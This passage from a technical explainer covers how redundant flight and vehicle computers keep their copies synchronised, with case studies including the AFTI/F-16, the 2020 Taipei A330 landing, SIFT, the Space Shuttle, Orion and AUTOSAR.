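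The differences stayed below the threshold that day, but the engineers found that in other conditions, particularly at high angles of attack, the same single sensor failure would have made all three computers fail over to the analogue backup. Unlike a false alarm with healthy hardware, this case involved a real but minor fault that the redundancy should have tolerated. It could have disabled all three computers because they responded to it at different times.

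Separate clocks also complicated work on the ground. The preflight self-test gave valid results only if the three computers were synchronised for it. A diagnostic mode let the pilot read the computers' memory but halted the normal flight calculations, and the three computers entered and left it at slightly different moments. When a pilot used this mode while steering on the ground with the rudder pedals, a computer failed the comparison.

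Mackall makes two main recommendations based on this record. Systems that vote or compare channels must work on congruent inputs, meaning that every channel uses the same value for each sensor. This requires simultaneous sampling and a proper way to select the value. Designers should also avoid random characteristics that can't be measured, such as unsynchronised operation. Where they can't limit the skew, they need enough extra tests to predict its effects statistically. Tests should include sensor noise and push every compared value to its physical limits, including its fastest rate of change.

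The report calls the system untestable because no one could test every possible timing relationship between the three computers, and the flight record strongly supports this criticism. The report also describes the benefits of asynchrony as only postulated, but this is weaker evidence against the design because the programme did not compare it with a synchronised version in lightning or interference. The alarms also became less of a problem after the engineers made 129 software changes in 13 releases. Mackall notes that the later flights, which evaluated the fighter's performance on missions, revealed no new anomalies from asynchronous operation.

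### Command and monitor on the A330

The Airbus A330 has three primary flight control computers, each with two channels. The command channel calculates the orders for the control surfaces, and the monitor channel calculates them separately. If the two results differ by more than a threshold, the computer disengages.

One of the A330's three computers is the master, and the others can take over from it. If a chip fails in the master, its two channels disagree, the whole computer drops out, and a healthy pair of channels in the next computer takes control. The system therefore doesn't have to identify the faulty channel or take a majority vote on each order.

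But the two channels in a pair run asynchronously, so they can read a moving pedal at slightly different times and change mode one after the other. The threshold has to allow for these differences, as it did with the fighter's three computers. If it doesn't, a healthy pair will shut itself down, and the computer that takes over may do the same.

### Taipei, 14 June 2020

China Airlines flight CI202 was arriving at Taipei's Songshan airport from Shanghai with 76 passengers and 11 crew, according to Aviation Safety Network. World of Aviation reports that the runway was 2,600 metres long and wet. During the approach, visibility fell in a thunderstorm and the tower warned of a tailwind. The captain asked for a stronger setting of the autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after landing.

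AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the Taiwan Transportation Safety Board's findings and sequence of events. The aircraft touched down at 17:46:54 at a ground speed of 147 knots, and the ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, began to rise. Three seconds after touchdown, the flight recorder registered a fault in the autobrake. A second later it registered faults in all three primary computers, and the spoilers retracted.

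The board found that a rudder-order monitor had tripped in all three computers without good reason. At touchdown, the computers switch from a flight control law to a ground control law, which changes how they turn the pilot's inputs into orders. At that moment, the command and monitor channels were unusually far out of step and the pilot was using the pedals. Together, these conditions pushed the difference between the two channels' rudder orders over the threshold.

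The pedal position matters because a delay between the channels is harmless if both laws call for the same rudder. Suppose the flight law turns the current pedal position into 4 degrees of rudder and the ground law turns it into 10. While only one channel has changed law, their orders differ by 6 degrees, even though both channels are following their rules correctly. With the pedals centred, both laws might call for no rudder, and the monitor would detect no difference. Moving the pedals can add to the difference because the channels also read them at different times.

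When computer 1 failed, control passed to computer 2 and then to computer 3, but the channels in each were also far out of step, so the same monitor tripped in both. The computers had separate hardware, but this was a common-mode failure because they shared the pedal input, the change of control law and the monitor design. A spare computer could help only if its two channels happened to be closer in step.

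The loss of the primary computers disabled three systems that slow the aircraft:

| System | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least one working primary computer |
| Autobrake | At least two working primary computers |
| Thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards | An unlock signal from computer 1 or computer 3 |

If only computer 1 had failed, all three systems could still have worked. The crew could steer and move the main control surfaces throughout, because the flight controls fell back to direct law, a simpler mode that does not need the primary computers. But the pilots could now slow the aircraft effectively only by pressing the brake pedals.

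Five seconds after touchdown, the captain asked twice whether the autobrake was on, and the first officer replied that it was not. At 17:47:04, about five seconds after the question, the captain called for manual braking and pressed the pedals fully. At roughly 140 knots, the aircraft covers about 350 metres in five seconds. The first officer then reported that the reversers had not deployed, and the captain asked him to help brake. The aircraft stopped at 17:47:36, 30 feet (about 9 metres) before the end of the runway.

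The board suggests that three other factors, the tailwind, the runway's condition and the manual braking, may explain why the aircraft stopped with less runway left than the calculated margin of 172 feet. Paint and rubber deposits may have reduced braking over one stretch near the far end. The runway met the relevant standards, and the aircraft had touched down in the correct zone. The board found that the crew had followed their procedures. It warned that with a longer flare before touchdown or a worse runway, the aircraft could have overrun even if the pilots had braked fully as soon as they noticed the autobrake failure.

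While the investigation continued, Taiwan's civil aviation authority advised A330 operators to have crews calculate in advance the distance needed to land on a wet runway, and consider another airport if it was too long. If the autobrake failed, crews were to switch promptly to another braking system or brake manually. This advice reduced the danger of an overrun but could not prevent the computers from dropping out.

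A workshop found no fault in computer 1. Its stored test record indicated that the problem lay in the comparison between the command and monitor channels, rather than in the hardware. Airbus found no other case in its service records in which all three primary computers of an A330 or A340 had failed at touchdown. By April 2020, the aircraft in those families with an electrical rudder had completed 8.7 million flights and 44.3 million flight hours.

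One event in about 8.7 million flights suggests that the combination of conditions is very rare, although a single event gives only a rough idea of its frequency. A test programme would have been unlikely to find the problem by chance. At a thousand simulated landings a day, with timing and pedal movements as varied as in service, engineers would need almost 24 years to match that number of flights. They would do better to set the skew to its largest possible value in all three computers and then move the pedals as the control law changes. The AFTI/F-16 engineers found that testing at a predetermined worst-case skew improved their results, but the tests still missed some errors.

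Daniels (2021) drew attention to the report and its finding that the pairs were not synchronised closely enough in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a message to a system safety mailing list. The title fits only loosely, because the board identified no component that behaved arbitrarily. As in a Byzantine failure, though, healthy channels ended up with conflicting values for the same quantity, and the system could not reconcile them before it acted.

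### The same error in two designs

On flight 44 and in Taipei, the pilot was using the rudder pedals as the program crossed a boundary between two ways of handling them. The fighter was at the speed where the fader removes the pedal command, and the airliner was changing from its flight law to its ground law. In both cases, crossing the boundary turned a small mismatch into a large difference in the commands. A monitor that measured only the size of that difference then rejected healthy computers.

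The fighter's computers rejected one another because the mismatch was between them. In the A330, the mismatch was between two channels inside each computer, so each computer rejected itself. The A330's designers had avoided the need to compare three computers with one another, but skew was still a problem wherever they compared two channels.

A longer wait before the monitor acts would help with only some of these errors. On flight 44, the integrators started from different values and their commands kept diverging, so the four-cycle delay gave no protection. If the difference in Taipei came mainly from one channel changing law before the other, it would have disappeared once both had changed, and a longer wait might have kept the computers running. But it would also give a real fault more time to move the rudder.

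Common inputs would have removed the trigger in both cases. If the fighter's computers had used the same airspeed, the fader would have passed the same pedal command in each. If each pair of channels in the A330 had used the same pedal reading and changed law at the same step, their rudder orders would have matched. Even with closer synchronisation, the fighter's backup would still have failed to engage, its aerodynamic model would have covered only up to 10 degrees of sideslip, and the runway in Taipei would have been wet.

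In a command and monitor pair, however, sharing inputs weakens the check. A monitor channel that takes its pedal reading from the command channel can't detect an error in that reading. The two channels have to agree on a value without either relying on the other's reading to be correct.

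## How are the copies kept in step?

Two replicas can use the same reading without either depending on the other to be correct, if several sensors measure the same quantity and the replicas exchange readings before they compute. Designers build the control cycle around this exchange. In a synchronised cycle, the replicas align their clocks, sample the sensors together, exchange readings until they all have the same set, select one value, compute, vote, and release the output at a fixed time.

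### One cycle from start to finish

Consider a better-protected version of the car's brakes, with four computers, A to D, and three pedal sensors, one each on A, B and C. The cycle lasts 10 milliseconds. A message takes at most 0.4 milliseconds to arrive and healthy clocks differ by at most 0.1, so each exchange needs 0.5 milliseconds. Every computer follows the same timetable on its own clock:

| Time in the cycle | Step |
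|---|---|
| 0 ms | A, B and C sample their sensors and send the readings |
| 0.5 ms | Every computer relays the readings it has received |
| 1 ms | Every computer settles on one set of readings and selects a value |
| 1 to 5 ms | Every computer calculates the brake command |
| 5 ms | Every computer sends its command to the voter |
| 5.5 ms | The voter compares the commands |
| 6 ms | The brakes apply the winning command |

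Suppose the third sensor is faulty, and the three readings are 40.2, 40.5 and 71.0. After the two rounds of messages, each computer takes the majority value from its copies of each reading. All the healthy computers then have the same three numbers, even if one computer sent different numbers to different receivers.

The inputs are now congruent, as Mackall recommended. Lala and Harper distinguish congruence from validity, which means the value is correct. The exchange gives only congruence, since the faulty 71.0 is now in every computer's set. Validity depends on having more than one sensor. The computers can't vote on the three readings bit for bit, because even healthy sensors differ slightly. Instead, they can discard any reading that is out of range or has changed impossibly fast, then combine the rest.

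Mid-value selection takes the middle reading, here 40.5. If the computers had averaged all three instead, each would have used 50.6. Their commands would still have matched, but the car would have braked too hard.

Unlike the AFTI/F-16's computers, these computers all apply the same rule to the same set, so they start the calculation from identical bits. Changes of mode, such as the A330's change of control law at touchdown, can go through the same procedure.

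The brakes wait until 6 milliseconds even if every command is ready earlier. Engineers tune a controller for a particular delay between measurement and action, and a fixed release time keeps that delay constant.

Some of the participants that the exchange requires can be units simpler than processors. Lala and Harper describe a Draper system with three processors and several *interstages*, small devices that copy and relay data.

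### Aligning the clocks

The timetable works only while the clocks stay within 0.1 milliseconds (100 microseconds) of each other. If each clock can run fast or slow by 10 parts per million, two of them can drift apart by 20 microseconds every second and reach that limit in five seconds. The computers therefore have to keep correcting their clocks, and a single faulty clock must not spoil the correction.

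One method is to discard the extreme clocks and average the rest. Suppose A's clock is 3 microseconds ahead of a common reference, B's is 1 ahead, C's is 2 behind, and D's, which is faulty, is 40 ahead. The offsets are +3, +1, −2 and +40. Each computer drops the highest and the lowest, leaving +3 and +1, and sets its clock to their average:

(3 + 1) / 2 = +2.

The healthy clocks were up to 5 microseconds apart and now coincide. A plain average of all four clocks would have set them to +10.5 microseconds.

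A faulty clock may also show different times to different computers. Suppose D shows +40 to A but −40 to B. A still gets +2. B drops −40 and +3, averages +1 and −2, and gets −0.5. The two healthy clocks are now 2.5 microseconds apart, half the original spread.

This is the worst case. Let the offsets of the healthy clocks be *a* ≤ *b* ≤ *c*. A computer that reads the faulty clock as very fast arrives at (*b* + *c*)/2, and one that reads it as very slow arrives at (*a* + *b*)/2. These results differ by (*c* − *a*)/2, and any other faulty value gives a result between them. Apart from errors in reading the clocks, each round therefore at least halves the gap. If the clocks drift apart by 20 microseconds between rounds, the gap settles at no more than 40 microseconds before each correction and 20 after it.

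Three clocks are too few to stay synchronized if one is faulty. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes how the traditional method, in which each clock adopts the median of the three times, fails. Suppose A is at +3 and B at +1, and the faulty clock C shows +5 to A and −1 to B. A has the readings +5, +3 and +1, while B has +3, +1 and −1. Each clock's own time is the median, so neither makes a correction. If C continues to do this, A and B drift apart until the system fails.

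Wensley and colleagues report that no other rule for three clocks can prevent this, so the same limit applies to clocks as to the pedal readings. Their own rule needs four clocks to tolerate one fault. The computers first exchange clock readings in two rounds, so that all the healthy ones hold the same set. Each then ignores any value that is not close to at least two others and takes the median of the rest. If values within 6 microseconds of each other count as close, every computer ignores the +40 in the offsets above and takes the median of +3, +1 and −2, which is +1. The healthy clocks then agree on one value even if D gives misleading readings. The averaging rule needs only one round of readings but may leave a small gap between the healthy clocks.

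### SIFT and the Space Shuttle

The research institute SRI designed SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance) for NASA, which was studying airliners that would save fuel by being less naturally stable and would depend on computers to stay under control. SIFT's processors were ordinary minicomputers, and most of its fault tolerance was in the software.

The flight program consists of tasks that repeat in short iterations, and several processors run each critical task. Each processor writes its result to its own memory, which the others can read but not change, so a faulty processor can't overwrite another's data. A processor that needs the result reads all the copies and usually takes a two-out-of-three vote.

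The processors vote only at the beginning of each iteration, on the data that the next calculation will use. They therefore have to be on the same iteration but need not be on the same instruction, and the design tolerates a skew of up to 50 microseconds. Without correction, the clocks would have to match to about 1.4 parts per billion to stay within that limit for a ten-hour flight. Wensley and colleagues considered such requirements unreasonable, so the processors resynchronise periodically.

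The most urgent tasks run in *subframes* of typically 2 milliseconds, and their results are available to other tasks in the next subframe. It doesn't matter exactly when a processor does the work within the subframe. Wensley and colleagues even consider small timing differences useful, because if an electrical disturbance hits several processors at once, they will be at different points in the task and the disturbance is less likely to corrupt all the copies in the same way.

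SIFT can also run a task on more processors when the task becomes more critical. A program called the global executive, which runs on several processors, checks for patterns in the recorded errors and moves tasks away from faulty units. It waits for several errors before rejecting a processor, so that a brief disturbance doesn't cause it to reject a healthy one.

The Space Shuttle's computers came from another line of development. Lala and Harper describe an F-8 fighter that NASA and the Navy had converted for research. In 1976, three IBM AP-101 computers replaced its single Apollo computer. The three computers began each cycle together, and their outputs had to match bit for bit. This work helped prove the methods for the Shuttle, which used four computers of the same type. The Shuttle had to be able to complete its mission after any one failure and return safely after any two.

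The Shuttle's designers worked before the theory of Byzantine faults was available, but Lala and Harper judge that the design came very close to meeting the theory's conditions. The four computers were fully interconnected, but they used the required two rounds of exchange only for some inputs the designers considered critical. A separate problem with starting the computers in step delayed the first launch in 1981.

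Replicas commonly stay in step by signalling to each other at the end of an iteration and starting the next one together. Lala and Harper object that this makes synchronisation the application programmer's job, which becomes difficult when tasks run at different rates and exchange data. Draper put the synchronisation into hardware instead. Each channel derives its clock from a majority vote among several clocks, and every instruction takes the same number of ticks in every channel. This keeps the channels in step from one instruction to the next, so the application program needs no synchronisation code.

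### A timetable for the network

The computer scientist Hermann Kopetz extended the timetable to communication. In his time-triggered architecture, each computer sends its messages in time slots that the designers have fixed in advance, so an empty slot reveals a failure.

As with the slow valve, two computers with healthy clocks can still record different times for the same event. If they drop fractions of a millisecond, one clock might read 4.98 milliseconds when a message arrives while the other reads 5.02, so one computer records 4 and the other records 5.

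Kopetz's solution is a *sparse time base*, which Poledna and colleagues explain restricts relevant events to particular points on the common time scale. Suppose the computers may send messages only at whole milliseconds, and each clock is within 0.05 milliseconds of the common time. If we ignore travel time, every receiver will give a message sent at time 5 a timestamp between 4.95 and 5.05, and will round it to 5.

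Rounding works here, unlike in the chemical plant, because the system never creates an event near 4.5 or 5.5. But a pilot can press a button at any time, so the replicas still have to exchange messages to agree on one time for each outside event. They then treat it like any other event.

### The Orion spacecraft

NASA's Orion capsule uses a commercial technology of this kind, time-triggered Ethernet. ESA's *Time-Triggered Ethernet* explains that it carries scheduled and unscheduled traffic on the same network. Tech Briefs' *TTEthernet switch* describes Orion's version as a large redundant network that links the vehicle management computers with the avionics, the power and data units and other major systems. Tech Briefs also describes network cards that store the timetable for such a network in tables that schedule each packet. The cards can use a different table for each minor frame, which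 is a subdivision of the computing cycle.

In April 2026, Orion carried four astronauts towards the Moon on the Artemis II mission. Its computers handle everything from life support to the engines, according to HotHardware's *NASA Built A Computer For Artemis II That Can't Fail*. Military Embedded Systems reports that the vehicle has only about 40 switches. Orion has two vehicle management computers, each with two flight computer modules, according to NASA.

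Each of these four modules contains two processors that check each other, so eight processors run the flight software in parallel. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026), which excerpts an article by Logan Kugler, explains that when radiation causes an error in one processor, the two in that module disagree and the module sends nothing. Engineers call such a module *fail-silent*. The system keeps the modules in a fixed order of priority and uses the output of the first one that has not gone silent.

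If each pair of processors catches every error, Orion's modules have only fail-stop faults, so the system can lose three of its four modules and still work. This is not a majority vote, although TechRadar's headline says that the computer "votes on every move". Kugler presents the arrangement as simpler than voting among three computers, but it uses eight processors to get four modules and relies on the two processors in a pair not making the same mistake.

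The A330's computers were also self-checking pairs, but their channels ran on separate clocks. Two processors running in lock-step on the same inputs don't need a threshold for comparing their outputs, and the timing skew that tripped the A330's monitors can't arise between them.

The modules also have to stay in step, even though nobody compares their outputs. If the first module goes silent during an engine burn, the second module's next command continues the burn smoothly if it has the same state, but jumps if its integrators have drifted. Common state also limits the damage if two receivers disagree about whether the first module has gone silent, because the modules they follow will be sending the same command.

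NASA's SLS rocket uses voting, while the Orion capsule it launches uses self-checking pairs (Hodson, *There's A Traitor Among Us*). A time-triggered network can support either approach. *Notional 1FT Voting Architecture with Time-Triggered Ethernet* (Loveless, 2016) outlines a system in which three computers run identical software and tolerate one Byzantine fault.

In case all eight processors have the same software error, Orion carries a separate backup with simpler, independently developed flight software. Unlike the Shuttle's backup, it runs on different hardware from the primary system. It also has a different operating system.

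### The same messages from different schedules

Fixed timetables suit a spacecraft whose designers know its tasks in advance, but they work less well for a computer that has to fit irregular jobs around its critical work. Several methods let replicas run their tasks in different orders while still giving every copy of a task the same data.

The timed messages of Poledna and colleagues, which become readable only after the sender's deadline, are one such method. If a task becomes ready at time *t* and has a deadline *d*, its message becomes valid at

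*t* + *d* on the same processor, and *t* + *d* + Δ + ε on another,

where Δ is the longest delivery time and ε is the largest difference between two healthy clocks. A receiving task reads the newest version that was already valid when the task itself became ready. All processors know these times, so they choose the same version without exchanging any extra messages.

In the earlier case, an urgent task interrupts processor P just before P finishes a routine task that Q has already finished. If the routine task became ready at 0 milliseconds with a deadline of 10, and the urgent task becomes ready at 6, the routine task's new message is not yet valid, so both copies of the urgent task read the old version.

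The drawback is older data, since Q already had the new version and could not use it. Poledna and colleagues reduce the delay by replacing the deadline with the longest time the task can take. If analysis shows that the routine task always finishes within 7 milliseconds, its message can become valid at 7 milliseconds instead of 10. The operating system can handle all of this without involving the programmer, and it typically has to store only two versions of each message. But the processors must agree on when each task became ready, so a task that responds to an outside event must wait for that agreement.

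*Logical execution time* is a closely related method that treats every task as if it took a fixed period. The task reads its inputs at the start of the period and publishes its outputs at the end, no matter when the processor does the work. If the period is 10 milliseconds, a task that finishes after 3 milliseconds has the same effect on the rest of the program as one that finishes after 9. Engineers can move such a task to a faster processor or another core without changing which data the other tasks receive.

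PALS ("physically asynchronous, logically synchronous") applies the idea to a whole network of computers. Engineers design the system as if all computers took each step at the same instant, then run it on separate clocks with a cycle long enough that timing differences don't affect the result. If the clocks differ by at most 1 millisecond, a calculation takes at most 6 milliseconds and a message takes at most 2 milliseconds, then the last message arrives no more than 9 milliseconds after the first computer starts. A cycle of at least 9 milliseconds therefore ensures that every message arrives by the time the next step begins.

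A message can also arrive too early. If a fast computer finishes in 0.2 milliseconds and delivers its result in 0.3, the result may reach a computer that has not started the current step and will use it one step too soon. The sender therefore holds each message until every computer is certain to have started. These timing rules mean that engineers need to check only the synchronised version of the design. The three unsynchronised computers considered earlier could line up in 400 ways in every test, but under PALS all 400 produce the same sequence of results.

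*Reactors* are program components that respond to events, and every event has a timestamp called a tag. A reactor's output has the same tag as the input that caused it, however long the calculation took, and the system processes all events in the order of their tags. The programming language Lingua Franca is built on this model. The connections between reactors show which calculations can't affect each other, so the system can run those in parallel without changing the result.

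Between computers, a reactor has to know when it is safe to proceed. Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, use the rule that a receiver handles a message with tag *t* only at

*t* + *D* + *L* + *E*,

where *D* is the sender's deadline for sending the message, *L* is the longest delivery time and *E* is the largest clock error. By then, every message with an earlier tag must have arrived. If a computer breaks one of these limits, the system detects an error instead of silently processing events in the wrong order.

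### A brake assistant that lost frames

AUTOSAR, a car industry consortium, publishes standards for vehicle software. Its Classic Platform, for simple controllers, supports logical execution time. Its newer Adaptive Platform is for powerful computers that run functions such as driver assistance. Menard and colleagues found three sources of nondeterminism in the Adaptive Platform. First, programs consist of threads, whose relative timing is hard to control. Second, the order in which a component handles incoming messages is undefined. Third, the standard doesn't require messages to arrive in the order they were sent, and delivery times are unpredictable.

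Even a tiny program can go wrong as a result. In an example like theirs, a client asks a server to set a number to 1, add 2 to it, and report the result. The programmer expects 3, but the server may handle each request in a separate thread, and the threads may run in any order. If the number started at 0, the client can receive 0, 1, 2 or 3.

Menard and colleagues measured the effect in a more realistic program, a brake assistant that AUTOSAR provides as a demonstration. A camera component sends a video frame about every 50 milliseconds to a second computer, where four components process it in turn. The first receives the frame, the second finds the lane, the third looks for vehicles in that lane, and the fourth decides whether to brake. Each component runs every 50 milliseconds and reads a buffer that holds only the latest item.

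A small delay can make such a pipeline lose a frame. Suppose one component normally writes at 0, 50 and 100 milliseconds and the next one reads at 1, 51 and 101. If the second frame arrives at 52 instead of 50, the reader finds nothing at 51 and sleeps until 101. The third frame overwrites the second at 100, so the second is never processed. If the reader woke at 25, 75 and 125 instead, the same delay would not lose a frame. The component that detects vehicles needs both the frame and the lane information, and it may also combine a frame with lane information from a different one.

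Menard and colleagues ran the application on two small quad-core computers and counted lost inputs and mismatches over 100,000 frames. They repeated the experiment 20 times:

| | Original version | Version with reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest error rate | 0.018% | Not reported |
| Mean error rate | 5.60% | Not reported |
| Highest error rate | 22.25% | Not reported |
| Overall result | Lost and mismatched frames | "Correct and deterministic execution" |

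The brake assistant performed more than a thousand times worse in one run than in another, with the same program on the same hardware. In the best run it almost never lost a frame, so an engineer who saw only that run would have missed the problem. Menard and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to when the components happened to start, which determined how their 50-millisecond cycles lined up.

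For the second version, Menard and colleagues wrapped each component in a reactor and left its calculations unchanged. The four components have deadlines of 5, 25, 25 and 5 milliseconds, and each message between them has 5 milliseconds to arrive. A frame therefore takes at most 75 milliseconds to pass through all four, with 60 for the components and 15 for the messages. The component that looks for vehicles now waits for a frame and a lane with the same tag, and reports an error if only one of them arrives.

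The large error rates in the original version are good evidence of a real problem. The evidence that the repair works is weaker, because Menard and colleagues don't say how many frames the new version processed. They also estimated the time limits instead of deriving them from an analysis of the code. The four components ran on one computer, so the experiment did not test the method with clock errors between machines.

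The experiment showed that one copy of a program can process its inputs in a repeatable order, but it did not include replicas. The first component tags each frame with its arrival time. Two replicas would receive the same frame at slightly different times and tag it differently, so they would first have to agree on one tag, as they do for any other outside event.

The standard has since moved away from determinism. It used to include a "deterministic client", which gave programmers a more orderly alternative to threads. Menard and colleagues had already pointed out that this helped only within a single component, and not with the order of messages between components. Haraldsson, Basu and colleagues (2026) report in *An Investigation of the AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform from an Industry Perspective* that later releases have removed even the requirements for a deterministic client, so developers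 who need determinism must make special arrangements. They also note that engineers often try out automated driving on ROS 2, a robotics framework, while the industry uses AUTOSAR in practice. A team that moves a program from one to the other would have to check again that its messages arrive in a repeatable order.

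## What does synchronisation cost, and when is asynchrony the better choice?

A synchronised cycle depends on known limits for message delay, clock error and calculation time, and the replicas must exchange signals to stay within them. Each limit adds waiting time, and a fault in one replica can disturb the others through any of these signals. Some designers therefore leave the replicas on separate clocks. Others have to, because their network has no guaranteed maximum message delay.

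### The case for separate clocks

NASA's Dryden flight research centre had flown both synchronous and asynchronous systems by the mid-1980s. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) reports that supporters of asynchronous designs expected better protection against lightning, electromagnetic interference and battle damage, while supporters of synchronous designs claimed higher reliability and lower design and test costs.

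One argument for asynchrony is that it gives better protection against electrical disturbance and physical damage. In a typical synchronous system, each channel sends the others a signal at fixed points in the program. If a channel's signal doesn't arrive in time, the others treat it as failed and reject all its data. A lightning strike that disturbs these signals could therefore break up the group without damaging any processor. Channels with their own clocks don't need these signals. Their different timing may also keep a disturbance from corrupting the same calculation in all of them, as SIFT's designers argued. If a shell destroys one channel and its wiring, the rest can continue without regrouping. Independent channels also need less hardware, and each can act on its newest reading without waiting for the others.

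Most digital flight control systems of the time were nevertheless synchronous, including those of the F-18, the X-29 and an experimental F-15. The AFTI/F-16 was asynchronous, and Britain and Sweden had flown both kinds. The F-8 research fighter had three synchronised main computers but also carried REBUS, an experimental backup with three unsynchronised channels. Regenie and colleagues compared these systems with HiMAT, a remotely piloted research aircraft whose onboard computers were not synchronised with each other or with a computer on the ground.

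| System | Timing | Record |
|---|---|---|
| F-8 main system | Synchronous | No software faults seen in flight in about 1,750 hours, though later analysis found some |
| REBUS | Asynchronous, no data exchange between channels | No anomalies in ground or flight tests |
| HiMAT | Asynchronous | A landing with the wheels up, caused by a timing problem, and two lesser anomalies |
| AFTI/F-16, first phase | Asynchronous, with data exchange | Nine failures in 177.2 flight hours, seven of them linked to skew |

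REBUS avoided the AFTI/F-16's troubles because each channel calculated its command independently, using only its own sensors. The actuators then combined the channels' commands. The control program was also simple, with little more than the functions needed to fly home and land.

Regenie and colleagues conclude that the choice between synchronous and asynchronous timing did not by itself determine the number of problems, and that complexity had a major effect. They suggest that a simple asynchronous system without complicated data exchange may be easier to develop than a synchronous one of the same size. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The four systems differed in many ways besides timing, and REBUS performed a far easier task than the AFTI/F-16. The comparison also included no trial of lightning, interference or battle damage, so it did not test the main argument for asynchrony.

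### Waiting for the slowest permitted step

The delay that synchrony adds is easier to calculate. The four brake computers in the previous section apply their command 6 milliseconds after sampling the pedal, because the timetable allows for the slowest messages and the longest calculation. On an ordinary cycle, a message might take 0.1 milliseconds and the calculation 1 millisecond. Two rounds of exchange, the calculation and a final message to the voter would then take 1.3 milliseconds, and the command would wait another 4.7 milliseconds before being applied.

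Part of the delay comes from agreeing on the inputs. A deterministic protocol that tolerates *f* faults needs at least *f* + 1 rounds of messages in the worst case. For example, a computer may crash while sending its reading, so that only one other computer receives it. That computer can pass the reading on in the next round, but it may also crash partway through. Each crash can disrupt only one round, so at least one of the *f* + 1 rounds has no crash, and after it all the surviving computers hold the same readings.

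*IGOR*, by Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues, describes the delay and network traffic these rounds add in a large vehicle. Each round must last as long as the slowest message takes to arrive. On a common type of aircraft network, a single packet can take 3 to 4 milliseconds, so two rounds can take 6 to 8 milliseconds and three can take 9 to 12. The messages also grow from round to round. For four replicas to agree on 250 bytes of sensor data, each must broadcast 2,250 bytes in the second round, which no longer fits in one packet. Time-triggered networks deliver packets faster, but the replicas often run their communication task only every 10 milliseconds or more, so the rounds remain long.

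### Calculating before agreeing

IGOR reduces this delay by having the replicas calculate while they agree on which sensor reading to use. Each replica calculates a result for every sensor's reading in parallel, using a separate processor core for each. The replicas then keep the result for the chosen reading and discard the others. The delay is roughly the time taken by the slower of the two jobs, instead of the sum of both.

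An ordinary agreement protocol would not be enough. Suppose there are four replicas, one of them faulty, and a faulty sensor sends 41 to one healthy replica and 45 to the other two. The protocol might choose 41, but only one healthy replica would have calculated a command from that value, and its command could not outvote the faulty replica's.

IGOR therefore accepts a reading only if at least three of the four replicas report receiving it. At most one of the three is faulty, so at least two healthy replicas have the right result ready, which is enough for a majority at the actuators. If the third healthy replica lacks the result, it copies the new state from the others while they send their commands.

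Loveless and colleagues built a prototype of IGOR on Raspberry Pi computers with NASA's flight software framework. It reduced the delay from sensor to actuator by a factor of up to 1.75 compared with the best existing methods. When tolerating one fault, it was as fast as an unreplicated computer for calculations of 10 milliseconds or longer. In a separate analysis of randomly generated task sets, using IGOR for the tasks that would otherwise miss their deadlines made 1.88 times as many sets feasible with one fault tolerated, and 3.22 times as many with two.

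IGOR needs extra computing because it does three calculations for three sensors. Average spare processor capacity fell by 1.1 to 20 per cent in systems designed to tolerate one fault and by 3.3 to 38 per cent in those designed to tolerate two, even though IGOR did the extra computing only for tasks that needed it.

A further experiment used software from Orion's 2019 test of its launch abort system, which pulls the capsule away from a failing rocket. The program ran every 25 milliseconds, and its calculations took about 9.6 milliseconds. Having the computers agree before calculating added 10 milliseconds, so they had to read the sensors for the next cycle before the last command had taken effect. In the simulation, the abort tower rocked back and forth after ignition. With IGOR, there was no added delay and the vehicle was more stable. Loveless and colleagues don't report retuning the controller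 for the longer delay, which might have reduced the rocking.

IGOR recovers much of the time spent on agreement, but it still needs deterministic calculations and synchronised rounds, so a failure of synchronisation would affect it.

### When the synchronisation fails

Early tests of the F-8 produced failures of this kind. One channel occasionally lost synchronisation, and sometimes all three failed to synchronise when the engineers switched them on. The program tried to synchronise at a point where its timing varied. Regenie and colleagues report that no further anomalies arose after the engineers corrected the timing problems.

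*Quadruplex Digital Flight Control System Assessment* (Mulcare, Downing and Smith, 1988), a simulator study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested a system with four channels. When several channels were stopped and restarted, the four sometimes formed two synchronised pairs that would not synchronise with each other. An earlier simulation of the design had missed this because nobody had tried those conditions. In other tests, one channel kept losing synchronisation. The engineers first suspected the software, but the cause was a clock running outside its tolerance.

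A much more public failure delayed the first launch of the Space Shuttle. Chevers explains in *The Backup Flight System* that a review panel had called for a backup to the four main computers, partly because their synchronisation scheme was so complex. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, the crew and technicians could not start this backup on the fifth computer.

*The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) traces the problem to how the main computers told the time. They used their queue of scheduled tasks as a clock, because separate clocks would disagree slightly. The start time of the next task was always close to the present and was identical in all four computers.

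The first computer that the engineers switched on was an exception. Its queue should have been empty, so it could use its real clock. It then calculated a start time slightly in the future that would align the programs with the vehicle's telemetry.

About two years before the flight, a programming change placed an entry in the queue before this calculation, which made the computer treat a time in the future as the present. The error was harmless at first because the entry's time was only slightly ahead. About a year later, programmers lengthened a delay to fix an unrelated problem, which moved that time further ahead. From then on, each time engineers started the first computer, there was a 1 in 67 chance that the calculated start time would appear to have already passed. The operating system would then move the start to the next cycle.

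This happened 30 hours before the scheduled launch. Almost every task in the main computers then ran one cycle late. A few tasks, including the one that collected commands from Mission Control, took their start times from elsewhere and ran on time, so they appeared one cycle early relative to the rest. The main computers worked normally. But the backup monitored their data traffic and, to protect itself from a failing main system, ignored any line on which data arrived unexpectedly. When it started, it therefore ignored two of the four groups of data lines.

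Switching the computers off and on again that night cleared the problem, and the Shuttle flew on 12 April, two days late. The engineers found the full cause about eight hours after launch. One laboratory had apparently seen the same failure four months earlier without recognising it.

Garman notes that the error was not critical to flight and that the four main computers stayed synchronised. It still shows a weakness of synchronisation, because all the replicas depended on one start time and so shared the same error, which voting could not detect. The designs were also poorly matched. The main computers ran tasks by priority, while the backup gave each task a fixed slot, and late in development programmers had adapted the main system to appear regular enough for the backup to follow.

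### When no limit on delay exists

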